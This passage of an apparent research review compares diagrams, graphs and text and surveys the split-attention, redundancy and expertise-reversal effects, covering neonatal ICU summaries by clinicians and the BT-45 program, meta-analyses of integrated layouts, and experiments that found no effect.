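People who favour diagrams can object that the experiment tested one visual language, on a kind of logic that suits text, and that a different diagram, such as a decision tree, might have done better. Green later took a similar view. In *Thinking about visual programs*, Green and Blackwell (1996) argue that simple comparisons between diagrams and text are inappropriate in programming, having found that the vast majority of the literature just asserted that visual programming would be better. *Cognitive Questions in Software Visualisation* replaces the general question with the narrower one of which kind of visualisation suits which information, uses and users.

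Cognitive fit is consistent with Larkin and Simon's account, in which a display may make one inference easier and another harder. The LabView result is harder to reconcile with their account. Both versions of each program contain the same information, and the wires connect related parts, so they should have been easy to follow. One partial explanation may be that program text is usually indented, so position on the page shows which actions belong to which condition. That makes the text partly diagrammatic by Larkin and Simon's definition. Another is that a wire can connect two symbols that are far apart. Larkin and Simon also assumed that shifting attention takes almost no effort, which is much more plausible for a sketch of three pulleys than for a page of crossing wires.

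### Layout that beginners cannot read

Two circuit diagrams can have the same components and connections but differ in how easy they are to understand. An experienced designer puts the parts that work together close to each other, in an arrangement other designers will recognise, with white space around them. This layout has no formal meaning, and a computer would treat the two diagrams as identical. Marian Petre, who studied how professionals read such diagrams, calls this use of layout "secondary notation".

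Experts use a diagram's layout to decide where to look. Beginners may miss a meaningful grouping, or see meaning in two symbols that are close together only because there was room. Petre (1995), in *Why looking isn't always seeing*, concludes that the difference between text and graphics matters less than how well a representation supports the conventions that experts expect. If software draws a diagram automatically and places boxes to keep lines from crossing, an expert may therefore look for meaning in groupings that have none.

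Training may make diagrams useful to reviewers in general and still leave some of them better off with text. Supporters of diagrams can argue that most reviewers lack practice with them and that training would close the gap. There is some evidence that people can learn from graphical methods. *Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Graphical and Sentential Logic Teaching* (Stenning, 1995) compared undergraduate logic courses that used Hyperproof, a graphical computer program, with traditional courses that taught students to manipulate formulas. What students learned carried over to verbal reasoning problems, but students differed in aptitude, and Stenning advised taking those differences into account when choosing a teaching method.

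Petre's conclusion fits Larkin and Simon's account, in which a diagram is of little use to someone who hasn't learned to read it.

### Graphs that show everything

The best-known case of professionals doing better with text than with graphs comes from a neonatal intensive care unit, where monitors show a baby's heart rate, blood oxygen and carbon dioxide, blood pressure and two temperatures as lines moving across a screen. In an experiment that Law and colleagues published in 2005, 40 doctors and nurses saw half of a set of cases as graphs and half as written summaries, and chose what to do in each case from a list of 18 actions. They chose more of the appropriate actions after reading text, and they were no slower. Most still said they preferred the graphs, which supports Vessey and Galletta's advice not to choose a display by asking people what they like.

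van der Meulen, Logie and colleagues (2008), in *When a Graph is Poorer Than 100 Words*, repeated the comparison and added summaries by a computer program, BT-45. They took 24 recordings of about 45 minutes from babies whom the Edinburgh unit had treated in the past. A senior doctor and two experienced nurses wrote one set of summaries, and BT-45 produced another. The 35 participants each saw eight cases as graphs, eight as the clinicians' text and eight as the computer's text, with up to three minutes per case. They did not know that a computer had produced some of the texts.

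The score for a case was the share of appropriate actions the participant chose, minus the share of inappropriate ones. Someone who chose 1 of 2 appropriate actions and 2 of 13 inappropriate ones would score 1/2 − 2/13, or 0.35. This is a hit rate minus a false-alarm rate, so a participant who chose every action would score 0.

| Staff | Graphs | Clinicians' text | Computer's text |
|---|---|---|---|
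| 8 junior nurses | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| 9 senior nurses | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| 9 junior doctors | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| 9 senior doctors | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| All 35 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.34 |

Participants scored 0.06 higher with the clinicians' text than with the graphs. The difference was statistically significant when van der Meulen and colleagues compared only those two conditions, as Law and colleagues had done, but the comparison of all three conditions narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). The advantage was clearer in an analysis that treated the 24 cases as the units. Participants took an average of 73 to 79 seconds to choose their first appropriate action, with no significant difference between formats.

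Junior nurses gained the most, 0.12, compared with 0.03 or 0.04 in the other groups. One would expect this if inexperienced staff have trouble reading the graphs. For instance, when a probe falls off a baby, its line on the graph drops suddenly to zero, and an experienced nurse is more likely to see at once that nothing is wrong with the baby. But the groups were small, with a lot of variation within each, and neither experiment found a significant difference between grades of staff.

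#### Format or selection?

The clinicians did more than put the graphs into words, so these results don't show that prose is a better format than a graph. They left out false readings from faulty or loose sensors and mentioned only obvious changes, such as a sustained rise or fall. They tried to avoid medical interpretation, and a computer scientist checked the summaries for it. Even so, participants who read the text were given a record that three experts had already filtered.

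The three clinicians who wrote the text also decided which actions counted as appropriate, so they may have unintentionally given more space to the evidence for their own answers. The experimenters made the comparison fairer in one respect by marking on the graphs only events that the text mentioned, such as a blood transfusion. However, the graph lines still showed every reading, including false ones.

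The computer's summaries help to roughly separate the two influences, since they are text but reflect different choices about what to include. If text itself were the advantage, they should have scored higher than the graphs too, but the scores were nearly the same, at 0.34 for the summaries and 0.33 for the graphs. This comparison is also imperfect, because several participants found the computer's text awkward or inconsistent, and bad writing could have cancelled out a benefit of the format.

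In *The Importance of Narrative and Other Lessons from an Evaluation*, Reiter, Gatt and colleagues (2008) examined where the computer's text fell short. It often described different events from the clinicians' text, with an average overlap of 0.21, where 1 means identical content. The researchers also broke down the scores by the main action each case called for, with three cases per action.

| Main action | Clinicians' text | Computer's text |
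|---|---|---|
| Adjust monitoring equipment | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| Manage temperature | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| No action | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Adjust air pressure support | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Adjust ventilation | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Remove breathing tube | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Clear airway by suction | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Support blood pressure | 0.45 | 0.55 |

The clinicians' advantage over the computer comes entirely from the first three rows. In the other five, the computer's text averages slightly higher, 0.34 against 0.30.

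The largest gap, for monitoring equipment, comes mainly from how BT-45 selects events. It ranks them by medical importance and gives a low rank to readings that it attributes to a sensor fault. This is sensible when a baby needs treatment, but it removes the crucial evidence when the sensor needs attention. In one case, the oxygen reading jumped to an implausible 19. The clinicians reported the spike, while BT-45 correctly classified it as false and omitted it. The computer's text then described oxygen falling to 8.1 and then falling to 9.3, and participants complained that this made no sense.

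The temperature cases suggest that well-written text can also keep together the information a reader must use together, an advantage that Larkin and Simon attributed to diagrams. In one case, both texts contain almost the same information, but BT-45 gives the baby's core and peripheral temperatures as separate figures and reports the fall in the peripheral temperature in a new paragraph. The clinicians covered both in one sentence, saying that the baby "is warm centrally" but the other temperature "drifts down". Over all 24 cases, BT-45 produced 18 paragraphs that mentioned only one of the two temperatures, and the clinicians wrote three.

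Reiter and colleagues blame the lack of an overview for the results in cases that needed no action. BT-45 listed individual values and changes but did not describe well how a reading had behaved over the whole period, which a nurse needs to know before deciding not to intervene.

The graphs did not get the same help as the text. A fair test would include a graph on which the three clinicians had removed the false readings and marked the changes they thought important. Such a graph might match their text or beat it. The unedited graph also has an advantage that the average scores may hide, since it still contains whatever a summary leaves out. In the equipment cases, staff who saw the full traces could see the false spikes. Neither paper gives the graph scores case by case, so it is unclear whether staff used the spikes.

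These experiments do not contradict Larkin and Simon's theory, because the graphs and the summaries did not carry the same information. But they limit what a designer can infer from the theory, since a display that makes every reading easy to find may still leave a busy nurse unsure which readings to look for. Van der Meulen and colleagues suggest that computer-written text could accompany the graphs instead of replacing them, but say someone would first have to test whether two formats help more than one.

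## What the split-attention effect is and when it occurs

If nurses had a written summary beside the graphs, as van der Meulen and colleagues suggested, they would have to connect the two. To check a sentence about falling oxygen, a nurse would have to remember it while finding the right line on the screen and the right minute on that line. The split-attention effect is the harm this extra work does. People do worse when sources they must combine are apart than when the same sources are physically integrated, for example by printing each sentence at the point on the graph it describes.

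Nearly all the evidence on the split-attention effect comes from research on teaching. Ayres and Sweller, in *The Split-Attention Principle in Multimedia Learning*, say that the effect occurs when learners who study integrated information outperform learners who study the same information in separate pieces. In most of these experiments, doing worse therefore means scoring lower on a test after the lesson.

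### Searching while remembering

A short problem from school geometry shows where the extra work comes from. Two parallel lines, AB and CD, run across the page. A third line crosses AB at F and CD at G, and continues to E beyond F and to H beyond G. Angle HGD is 120°, and the task is to find angle EFB. Below the diagram, the textbook prints the solution:

1. Angle GFB = 120° (corresponding angles between parallel lines are equal).
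2. Angle EFB = 60° (angles along a straight line add up to 180°).

A student can't understand either line without the diagram, and the diagram alone doesn't contain the solution, so the student has to go back and forth between the text and the diagram. The table shows how a student works through the first line.

| What the student does | What the student has to keep in mind |
|---|---|
| Reads line 1 | The name GFB, the value 120° and the reason |
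| Searches the diagram for G, F and B | The name, the value, the reason and which letters are still missing |
| Matches the name to an angle | The angle's position, the value and the reason |
| Combines the two by finding HGD and checking that the angles correspond | The positions of both angles, the value and the reason |
| Returns to the text to find line 2 | The position and size of GFB, and the place in the text |

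Memory is most likely to fail during the search, when the student can no longer see the line that says what to look for. Even a student who treats GFB as one unit has to remember four things, which is about the limit Cowan estimates. A beginner who has to remember the three letters separately exceeds that limit. A student who forgets any of these items has to reread the line and start searching again. These counts are rough, and a practised student would need fewer units.

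Castro-Alonso, de Koning and colleagues (2021), in *Five Strategies for Optimizing Instructional Materials*, distinguish two kinds of mental effort here, neither of which teaches the student any geometry: switching attention between the sources and keeping information active during the switch.

In the integrated version, the book prints step 1 inside angle GFB and step 2 inside angle EFB. The student doesn't have to look for the letters, and the numbers give the order, so the student has more memory left for working out why the angles are equal. Roodenrys and colleagues (2012) describe a similar layout that also has arrows from each piece of text to the part of the diagram it explains.

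Larkin and Simon measured the same kind of search by counting the elements their reader had to look through. Cognitive load theorists are more concerned with what the reader has to remember while searching. On their account, the harm a search does depends on how full the reader's memory already is, so a short search can do more harm than a long one.

Eye movements provide some evidence that people hold more in memory when sources are further apart. Bauhoff, Huff and Schwan (2012) asked people to find the differences between two pictures of a mechanical clock, and varied the distance between the pictures. As the distance grew, people looked back and forth less often and looked longer each time. According to Ayres and Sweller, the researchers took this to mean that people were memorising larger chunks between glances. But holding more in memory doesn't always lead to worse results. Zhang, de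 Koning and Paas (2024), in *Does presentation size of instructional materials influence the split-attention effect?*, list the clock experiment among those in which distance had no effect on performance or on ratings of cognitive load.

### The founding experiments

Researchers discovered the effect while trying to explain a disappointing result. In the mid-1980s, the psychologist John Sweller and Graham Cooper had found that students learned algebra better from worked examples, which are problems with the solution written out, than from solving problems themselves. Tarmizi and Sweller (1988) tried to extend this finding to geometry. In the first experiments, according to Ayres and Sweller, students who had studied worked examples did no better than students who had practised by solving problems, and partly worked examples didn't help either.

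The examples followed the usual textbook layout, with the steps below the diagram. Tarmizi and Sweller suspected that matching steps to angles was using up the memory that worked examples normally save. In the last two experiments, they moved the steps into the diagram. Students who studied these integrated examples then made fewer errors and solved problems faster than students who had practised in the conventional way.

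The comparison group in those two experiments solved problems, so the case against the textbook layout depended partly on comparing results across experiments. Sweller, Chandler, Tierney and Cooper (1990) compared the two layouts directly, using coordinate geometry. Students who studied examples in the textbook layout again did no better than students who solved problems, but students whose examples had each step written at the relevant place on the diagram did better than both groups.

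Paul Chandler and Sweller then tested the idea in job training. In 1991 they published six experiments with materials from electrical engineering and biology. The first compared conventional and integrated instructions in an industrial training course, using materials that trainees could understand only by combining the separate parts. The integrated instructions gave better results throughout the three months of the study, so their advantage wasn't limited to the first encounter with a new layout. Chandler and Sweller (1992) found the same advantage for instructions that integrated text and diagrams in a normal training environment for Numerical Control, a language engineers use to program machines.

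These results make it more plausible that layout affects adults at work as well as schoolchildren. But the trainees were learning from instructions that were presumably correct, whereas a reviewer must consider that either source may be wrong.

### Text can split attention from text

In their second experiment of 1992, Chandler and Sweller used research reports in psychology and education, without diagrams. In such reports, passages that refer to each other are usually in different sections. To understand a difference between two groups in the results, for example, a reader may have to remember what the method section said about each group. Students who read an integrated version in the laboratory spent less time on it than students who read the conventional version but did better on the test questions, so extra study time cannot explain their advantage.

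Sweller and his colleagues had found a similar result in 1990 with two sets of written instructions for numerical control. Students who received a single text combining both sets needed less time and scored higher afterward than students who received the sets one after the other.

Physics examples can also split a student's attention. In a conventional example, the problem comes first and the equations follow, so the student has to remember what each number stood for or keep looking back. An integrated example would introduce each value where the problem mentions it. For instance, an example on finding acceleration might read: "A car starts from rest (u = 0) and reaches 20 metres per second (v = 20) in 5 seconds (t = 5), so a = (20 − 0) / 5 = 4." Ward and Sweller (1990) compared conventional examples, integrated examples and ordinary problem solving for problems of this type. The integrated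 examples led to the best test results, and results from the other two methods did not differ.

The split-attention effect can occur even when two texts are very close together. Learners of Chinese often study characters with pinyin, which spells out their pronunciation in Roman letters. The usual layout puts the pinyin to the right of a line of characters, so the learner has to work out which syllable belongs to which character. High school students learned more when Lee and Kalyuga (2011) put the pinyin directly under the characters.

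The split-attention effect concerns layout and does not show whether diagrams or text are better. When layouts were compared, both groups received essentially the same content, arranged differently. The same reasoning applies to two diagrams that a reader has to compare. A diagram with a long explanation on another page may work worse than a paragraph that puts each fact beside the claim it supports, even if the diagram would be easier to use on its own. Anyone who replaces prose with a diagram should therefore check what the reader still has to look up elsewhere.

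#### Separation in time

Sources can also be separated in time. In experiments published in 1991 and 1992, Mayer and Anderson used a silent animation and a spoken explanation to teach students how a bicycle pump works. Students who received both at once did better on later problems than students who heard the explanation before seeing the animation. In the 1992 experiment, students who received one after the other, in either order, did no better than students who received no instruction.

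Moreno and Mayer (1999) then divided a lesson on lightning into 16 short pieces, each with its own narration and animation. Ayres and Sweller report that few differences remained between students who received the narration and animation alternately and students who received them together. This fits the memory explanation well, because the two sources were still separate but the alternating group had to remember only a line or two at a time.

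### What the effect depends on

Separate sources are common, and many cause no trouble. Ayres and Sweller give three conditions for the effect, which concern how the sources relate to each other, how difficult the material is and how much the reader knows.

The split-attention effect occurs only when the reader needs both sources. In the geometry example, the reader can't find the angles named in the solution without the diagram, and can't solve the problem from the diagram alone. A caption that only describes what a diagram already makes clear doesn't cause the effect, however far it is from the diagram.

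The material must also be high in element interactivity, meaning that its parts have to be considered together. Leahy and colleagues (2003) give the example of using a graph of hourly temperatures to find out which of two days was cooler at 3 pm. Someone learning a list of foreign words, by contrast, can learn each one separately, so a bad layout wastes a little time but is unlikely to exhaust working memory.

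Experiments on software training support this condition. Sweller and Chandler (1994) taught students to use a computer-aided design and manufacture package. One group used a manual and a computer in the usual way. The other had only a manual, with the instructions written into pictures of the screen and keyboard. The manual-only group did better on a test that included using the real equipment, even though they had never used it before. The advantage appeared only for material in which many elements interacted, and Chandler and Sweller (1996) found the same pattern.

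Those results could also have meant that paper is a better medium for learning than a screen. Cerpa, Chandler and Sweller (1996) ruled this out by putting all the instructions for a spreadsheet program on the screen, each at the place where the student needed it. Students who learned this way did better than students who had a computer and a separate manual, but only on questions about complex tasks such as creating a formula. The groups did equally well on questions about simple tasks such as selecting a row. A test made up of easy questions could therefore miss the effect.

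Finally, the reader must lack the knowledge that would make merging the sources easy or unnecessary. An experienced geometry student who reads "corresponding angles" immediately knows which pair of positions to look for, so finding them in the diagram takes almost no searching.

An experiment by Mayer, Steinhoff, Bower and Mars (1995) appears to confirm this. University students read a 600-word text about lightning with five illustrations. One group saw each illustration next to the paragraph that described it, while the other had the illustrations in a separate booklet. Among students who knew little about weather, those with the integrated version did better on later problems. The layout made no difference for students who knew more. But the booklet illustrations also lacked the labels and captions that the other group received. The missing labels and captions may therefore have contributed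 to the difference, and their effect can't be separated from that of the layout.

Zhang and colleagues also list low working memory capacity among the conditions that favour the effect, as one would expect if a shortage of working memory causes it. Mayer and Sims (1994) found the opposite pattern for spatial ability. Simultaneous narration and animation helped students with high spatial ability but not those with low spatial ability. They suggested that the weaker students had to put so much effort into connecting the words to the pictures that they gained nothing from receiving them together. An integrated layout saves readers from searching for the matching parts of the text and diagram, but they still have to understand how those parts relate.

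The effect doesn't always occur, even under favourable conditions. Integrated layouts do better on average in pooled results, but Zhang and colleagues found no difference between layouts among 146 university students who studied how the kidney works.

### When integration makes things worse

The redundancy effect is worse performance when a source that is sufficient alone comes with another that repeats it. Writing all available text into a diagram to avoid split attention can cause this effect.

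One of Chandler and Sweller's 1991 experiments used a diagram of how blood flows through the heart, lungs and body, with text that described the same flow. Students could understand the diagram without the text. According to Castro-Alonso and colleagues, students did worse with the text inside the diagram than with the text separate from it, and the best approach was to leave the text out. Usually the layout with the text inside the diagram works better. The order was probably reversed here because students can ignore a paragraph at the side of the page, but can hardly avoid reading words printed across the part of the diagram they are studying. They then use working memory to check that the words and the picture agree, and learn nothing new from it.

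In the experiment by Blake and colleagues, Euler circles helped people even though they repeated the sentences, but the baseline was the sentences alone, which people found hard to use. In the blood-flow experiment, the relevant baseline is the diagram alone, which was easy to use. Larkin and Simon's distinction explains how both results can hold. Two sources may be informationally equivalent without being computationally equivalent, so adding the easier one to the harder one can help a great deal, while the reverse only gives people more to read. An experiment that compares a combination with just one of its parts cannot show whether the reader needed both.

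Although repetition can be harmful, Castro-Alonso and colleagues cite several studies in which a small amount helped. A few key words that repeat part of a spoken explanation take little effort to read, unlike a full paragraph.

#### Expertise reversal

Whether a source is sufficient alone depends on the reader. An electrical diagram that a trainee cannot follow without an explanation may be clear to someone with a few years of experience. Kalyuga, Chandler and Sweller (1998), in *Levels of Expertise and Instructional Design*, tested whether the best layout also depends on the reader's experience. They expected novices to need the text inside the diagram and more experienced learners to do better without the text.

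Their three experiments used explanations of electrical circuits. Novices needed the explanatory text, and integrating it with the diagram helped them. More experienced learners didn't need the text, and Ayres and Sweller report that these learners did better when it was separate from the diagram than when it was integrated. Researchers call this the expertise reversal effect. Yeung, Jin and Sweller (1998) found a similar reversal among people learning English as a second language, so the effect isn't limited to circuits.

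The more plausible explanation is that experienced learners, as with the blood-flow diagram, don't need the text and can't easily skip it when it is in the middle of the diagram. Knowing more about circuits is unlikely to make people worse at reading nearby text. The scores fit this explanation, but they don't directly measure what the learners read or ignored.

The reversal makes it hard to judge a layout from the page alone. The same diagram and text can cause split attention for one reader and redundancy for another, and a layout that helps a novice may hinder the same reader later. A layout that experienced designers find cluttered may be the right one for the beginners who will use it. Experimental results from students new to a subject may not hold for people who work in it every day, and an average over a mixed group can hide the fact that a layout helped some readers and hindered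 others.

One way to serve both kinds of reader is to let them decide when to see the text. Bétrancourt and Bisseret (1998) hid explanations inside a diagram, and each appeared in its place when the reader clicked. This worked better than putting all the text to the right of the diagram, and as well as showing it permanently inside. In a similar experiment by Erhel and Jamet (2006), pop-up explanations were better than permanent ones on some measures, including how well people drew inferences. Neither result shows directly that experts benefit, but an expert can leave the explanations closed. One weakness is that readers who wrongly believe they understand the diagram may never open the explanation that would correct them.

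Readers can also do some of the integration themselves. Roodenrys and colleagues taught students to circle the important parts of a separate text and diagram, join the matching parts with arrows and number the steps. These students did as well as students given a ready-made integrated version, and better than untrained students given the separate sources. They could also apply the technique to new material. The arrows record each match on the page, so the student doesn't have to find it again or keep it in mind while working on the next one.

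## How large the split-attention effect is and what causes it

Researchers who have pooled the experiments have a fairly good idea of how much integrated layouts help on average. Why they help is much less clear, because moving sources further apart has rarely made people learn less. In a study by Roodenrys and colleagues, drawing arrows helped students even though the text and diagram stayed apart, so making the connections may matter more than the distance between the sources.

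### The average benefit

To combine experiments that used different tests, researchers divide the gap between the two groups' average scores by the standard deviation of the scores. The result is called d, or g when it includes a small correction for sample size. If students with separate sources average 50 points, students with integrated sources average 56.3, and the standard deviation is 10, d is 0.63. This d is different from the d′ of signal detection theory, so a layout that raises test scores by 0.63 standard deviations may raise d′ by a different amount or not at all.

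Ginns pooled 50 studies in *Integrating information* (2006). Beege and colleagues (2019), in *Spatial Continuity Effect vs. Spatial Contiguity Failure*, report the average effect size as 0.85, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.68 to 1.02. *Contiguity*, a guide for lecturers from Australian Catholic University, reports it as 0.89 and notes that the studies covered separation in time as well as in space. As cognitive load theory predicts, the effect was larger for complex material, averaging 0.78, than for simple material, where the average of 0.28 was not significantly different from zero.

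Schroeder and Cenkci's 2018 meta-analysis, *Spatial Contiguity and Spatial Split-Attention Effects in Multimedia Learning Environments*, considered only separation in space. Across 58 comparisons with 2,426 people in total, the average benefit of reducing that separation was g = 0.63. According to Zhang and colleagues, the benefit appeared both on paper and on a computer screen, but was larger on paper.

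The table shows these averages as differences between two groups of students, assuming both groups' scores form bell curves of the same width.

| Average | Effect size | Overlap between the groups | Integrated group above the separate group's average | Chance that a random student from the integrated group scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ginns, simple material | 0.28 | 89% | 61% | 58% |
| Schroeder and Cenkci | 0.63 | 75% | 74% | 67% |
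| Ginns, complex material | 0.78 | 70% | 78% | 71% |
| Ginns, all material | 0.85 | 67% | 80% | 73% |

With an effect of 0.63, a student with the integrated version would outscore a student with the separate version about two times in three, compared with one in two if the layout made no difference. That is a useful gain for a change that adds no content, but many students with the separate version would still outscore students with the integrated one.

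Noetel, Griffith and colleagues (2022), in *Multimedia Design for Learning*, compared 29 reviews of research on teaching materials. Keeping related things together in space or time was among the design principles with the largest benefits. The 29 reviews include those by Ginns and by Schroeder and Cenkci, so this finding does not independently confirm theirs. Noetel and colleagues also found that good design helped more when students could not control the pace, as in a lecture. Reviewers can usually reread an AI system's output, so the averages may overstate what they would gain.

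*A meta-analysis of Richard Mayer's multimedia learning research* gives another reason for caution. It covers 181 studies that Mayer published with colleagues between 1990 and 2022, which tested many design principles. The average effect was g = 0.37, and effects became slightly smaller over the years. The abstract lists ten principles with large or medium effects. Spatial contiguity, Mayer's term for placing related words and pictures together, isn't one of them, although this could be because too few of the studies tested it.

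### Experiments that found no effect

Schroeder and Cenkci's comparisons averaged 42 people each, or about 21 per group. Even if integration always gave an advantage of 0.63, an experiment of that size would show no significant difference about half the time. One null result is therefore weak evidence against the effect. But some larger experiments published since 2018 have also shown no effect, and the pooled averages don't include them.

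Cammeraat, Rop and de Koning (2020), in *The influence of spatial distance and signaling on the split-attention effect*, tried to reproduce a 2012 result by Johnson and Mayer, who had given students a picture of a car's brakes with a short explanation either inside the picture or separate from it. Students with the integrated version did better on transfer questions, which ask people to apply what they have learned, for example by suggesting how to make brakes more reliable. Cammeraat and colleagues tested the same two versions on people recruited online. The 48 people with the integrated version averaged 2.10 points on the transfer questions, and the 43 with the separate version averaged 1.86. This difference of about 0.15 standard deviations was not significant, although groups of this size give about an 84 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.63 standard deviations. Both groups also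 recalled the explanation equally well and reported similar effort.

Online participants with an average age of 38 may read differently from psychology students in a laboratory. Cammeraat and colleagues think this explanation is unlikely, because earlier research found that people recruited this way pay about as much attention as other participants.

The experiment by Zhang and colleagues with 146 students began as an attempt to explain a contradiction in their own results. In 2023 they had found a split-attention effect with a kidney lesson on a sheet slightly larger than A3, but a year earlier they had found none with the same lesson on A4. They suspected that shrinking an integrated page crowds it, so that readers spend as much effort picking out the right piece of text as they save by having it nearby. To test this, they put both layouts on a computer screen, in a version about 50 centimetres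 wide and another about 33 centimetres wide, and gave students 12 minutes to study. These are the average scores on a comprehension test with 24 questions:

| Size on screen | Integrated | Separate |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 10.0 | 10.4 |
| Small | 9.9 | 9.2 |

Neither layout nor size made a significant difference, and there was no sign that the effect of layout depended on size. An experiment this large would detect an overall effect of 0.63 more than 95 percent of the time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the 2023 effect may not have replicated because the materials moved from paper to screen. The 2018 meta-analysis fits that suggestion, since it found a larger average effect on paper, but nobody has established why paper would matter.

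*Learning from Instructor-managed and Self-managed Split-attention Materials* (Gordon, Tindall-Ford and colleagues, 2016) found the usual advantage in a study of 78 primary-school students, who learned more about the water cycle from integrated materials than from separate ones. A few null results don't overturn an average from 58 comparisons, but they do suggest that the benefit varies a lot between sets of materials. A designer therefore can't count on a gain of 0.63, or any gain at all, on a particular page.

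### Does distance cause the harm?

If readers do worse because they must remember one source while searching the other, a longer search should do more harm. Pouw, Rop and colleagues (2019) tested this in three experiments in *The cognitive basis for the split-attention effect*. In the first, people had to combine information from two pictures while also doing a visual memory task. When the pictures were further apart, people did worse on the memory task but were no slower to combine the information. The second experiment, which was preregistered, used a picture and a written text. Greater distance made people slower but did not affect their performance on the memory task. If distance simply added to the load on memory, people should have done worse on the memory task in both experiments.

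In their third experiment, Pouw and colleagues used a lesson about the nervous system. One group saw the text integrated with the picture, a second saw the two a short distance apart, and a third saw them far apart. The two groups with separate text and pictures made fewer eye movements between them than the integrated group did. Increasing the distance did not reduce these movements further, and all three groups learned equally well.

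The separate versions of that lesson included cues that linked the text to the picture, which may have made the distance harmless. Cammeraat and colleagues therefore tested 107 psychology students in another experiment with the car brakes, varying distance and cues independently. The text was either 10 or 410 pixels from the picture, roughly 3 millimetres or 11 centimetres on a 24-inch screen. For half of the students, important parts of the picture had the same colours as the corresponding words. The students had 50 seconds to study. Among those without the matching colours, the average transfer score was 1.81 at both distances. Distance also had no significant effect on recall or reported effort, with or without matching colours.

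De Koning, Rop and Paas (2020), in *Effects of spatial distance on the effectiveness of mental and physical integration*, reached the same conclusion with a different task. They taught 92 university students ways of connecting a text about an electrical circuit with its pictures, and found no effect of the distance between text and pictures on the students' results.

One objection is that 11 centimetres is still only a glance away. These experiments didn't test readers who lose sight of one source completely because they have to scroll or switch between windows. A more basic problem, which Cammeraat and colleagues raise themselves, is that the brake materials produced no split-attention effect and so could not show whether distance makes the effect larger.

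#### When closer is worse

Moving text closer to one part of a picture may also move it closer to text about other parts. Beege and colleagues gave 98 students a drawing of a synapse, the junction between two nerve cells. For three groups, lines joined 21 text labels to the drawing, with an average line length of 1.9, 4.3 or 6.7 centimetres. A fourth group had all the text in a separate block above the drawing. Students with medium lines did best on the transfer questions, though not on questions about facts stated in the lesson. Students with the separate block did no worse overall than the three groups with labels.

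According to Beege and colleagues, short lines crowd the labels together, which makes readers' eyes jump between unrelated labels. They did not record eye movements, so this remains a hypothesis. In a second experiment, which used more uniform line lengths, 85 students learned how a Stirling engine works. The medium distance again led to the best transfer scores, and this time also the best recall.

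The separate block may have done well because it kept the numbered steps of the process in order. When the text was integrated into the drawing, each step had to go next to the part it described, so consecutive steps could end up far apart. This separation would matter for an argument or a record of events, where a reader often needs the previous step as well as the part of the picture that the current step describes.

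Separation can also make it easier to ignore text that isn't needed. *Avoiding split attention in computer-based testing* (2012) reports that most of the information students ignored was not directly relevant to the questions they were answering.

### Linking sources that stay apart

Signalling means adding cues, such as matching colours, labels or links, that show which parts of two sources belong together. It shortens the reader's search without moving anything, so it is often easier than redesigning the page. In a 1999 experiment that Cammeraat and colleagues describe, Kalyuga, Chandler and Sweller added colour coding to electrical circuit diagrams and the separate text about them. Students who saw the colours learned more and reported less effort than those who didn't.

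The pooled benefits of signalling are smaller than those of integration. Noetel and colleagues summarise four reviews of signalling, in which the average effects on learning were roughly 0.3 to 0.5. These reviews also include cues that only draw attention to something important, such as an arrow in an animation, so their averages don't isolate how well a cue connects two sources. In a separate 2016 review, Xie and colleagues found an average effect of 0.73 for placing related things together in space or time and 0.31 for cues such as colour. These two averages come from different experiments, so the comparison is only approximate.

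Reviews differ on who benefits from signalling. Richter and colleagues found in 2016 that it helped people with little prior knowledge but not people with a lot. In a much larger review two years later, Schneider and colleagues found similar benefits for both groups.

Cammeraat and colleagues had a less encouraging result with the brakes. Students who saw matching colours could later name 2.4 of the 6 coloured parts on average, compared with 1.7 for the other students, but the statistical support for this difference was weak. The colours had no effect on transfer. They may have helped students notice the names without helping them understand how the parts work together.

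Cues can also guide people through a spoken explanation. For *Look Over There! Dynamic Visual Guidance for AI-Narrated Slides*, Lian, Mei and colleagues (2026) built GuideSlide, which uses an AI model to write narration for slides. As a synthetic voice reads the narration, the system zooms in on the relevant region of the slide and highlights the item under discussion. They tested it with 24 people, who each watched two videos of about five and a half minutes on their own phones, one about MRI scanners and one about noise-cancelling headphones. Each person saw one topic with the zoom and highlights and the other as still slides with narration.

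| Measure | Zoom and highlights | Still slides |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension straight afterward (out of 9) | 6.54 | 5.54 |
| Comprehension after 24 hours (out of 8) | 5.12 | 4.46 |
| Reported workload (1 to 10) | 4.53 | 5.74 |

The immediate gain in comprehension was statistically significant, but the confidence interval runs from 0.08 to 1.92 points, so the real gain could be close to zero. The difference in comprehension after a day narrowly missed significance. On a questionnaire about attention, the largest difference was for the statement "I knew where to look at each moment".

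Lian and colleagues always used zoom and highlights together, so we can't tell from their experiment how much each contributed. Zooming also makes small print readable on a phone, which would help even if the right place were easy to find. But 15 of the 24 people mentioned losing sight of the whole slide when it zoomed, which would be awkward for anyone comparing two distant parts of it.

GuideSlide also depends on an AI model to place the highlights. Two raters checked 428 highlights on 80 lecture slides and judged about 9 percent of the placements partial or ambiguous, but found none on unrelated content.

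### Does cognitive load cause the harm?

Even if distance isn't responsible, separate sources might overload working memory in some other way. If so, people should report a lower load when they study integrated materials. Schroeder and Cenkci (2020), in *Do Measures of Cognitive Load Explain the Spatial Split-Attention Principle*, reviewed 41 comparisons that measured load and found that most did not support this prediction. They suggest that integrated layouts may instead encourage people to connect the words with the picture. The eye movements in Pouw and colleagues' third experiment fit this suggestion, since people with the integrated version made more connections between the two, but they didn't learn more.

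Noetel and colleagues point out that Schroeder and Cenkci's review counted how many comparisons favoured each conclusion without pooling the sizes of the differences. Those differences tended to show lower load with integrated layouts. Counting results can hide a modest effect when experiments are small. If integration lowered reported load by 0.3 standard deviations, an experiment with 21 people per group would find a significant difference only about one time in six. The review therefore shows that the evidence for the load explanation is inconsistent, but it doesn't refute the explanation.

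The measures of load are also questionable. Researchers usually ask people to rate how hard they worked or how difficult the material was. A student with a fixed time to study may work equally hard with either layout but get further with the better one, so the ratings would be the same even if the theory were right.

More detailed questionnaires try to separate extraneous load from germane load, the effort that goes into learning itself. In the synapse experiment by Beege and colleagues, ratings of the two correlated at 0.73, and students who reported more of either tended to score lower. Germane load is supposed to help people learn, so the students were probably rating something more general, such as how difficult they found the lesson.

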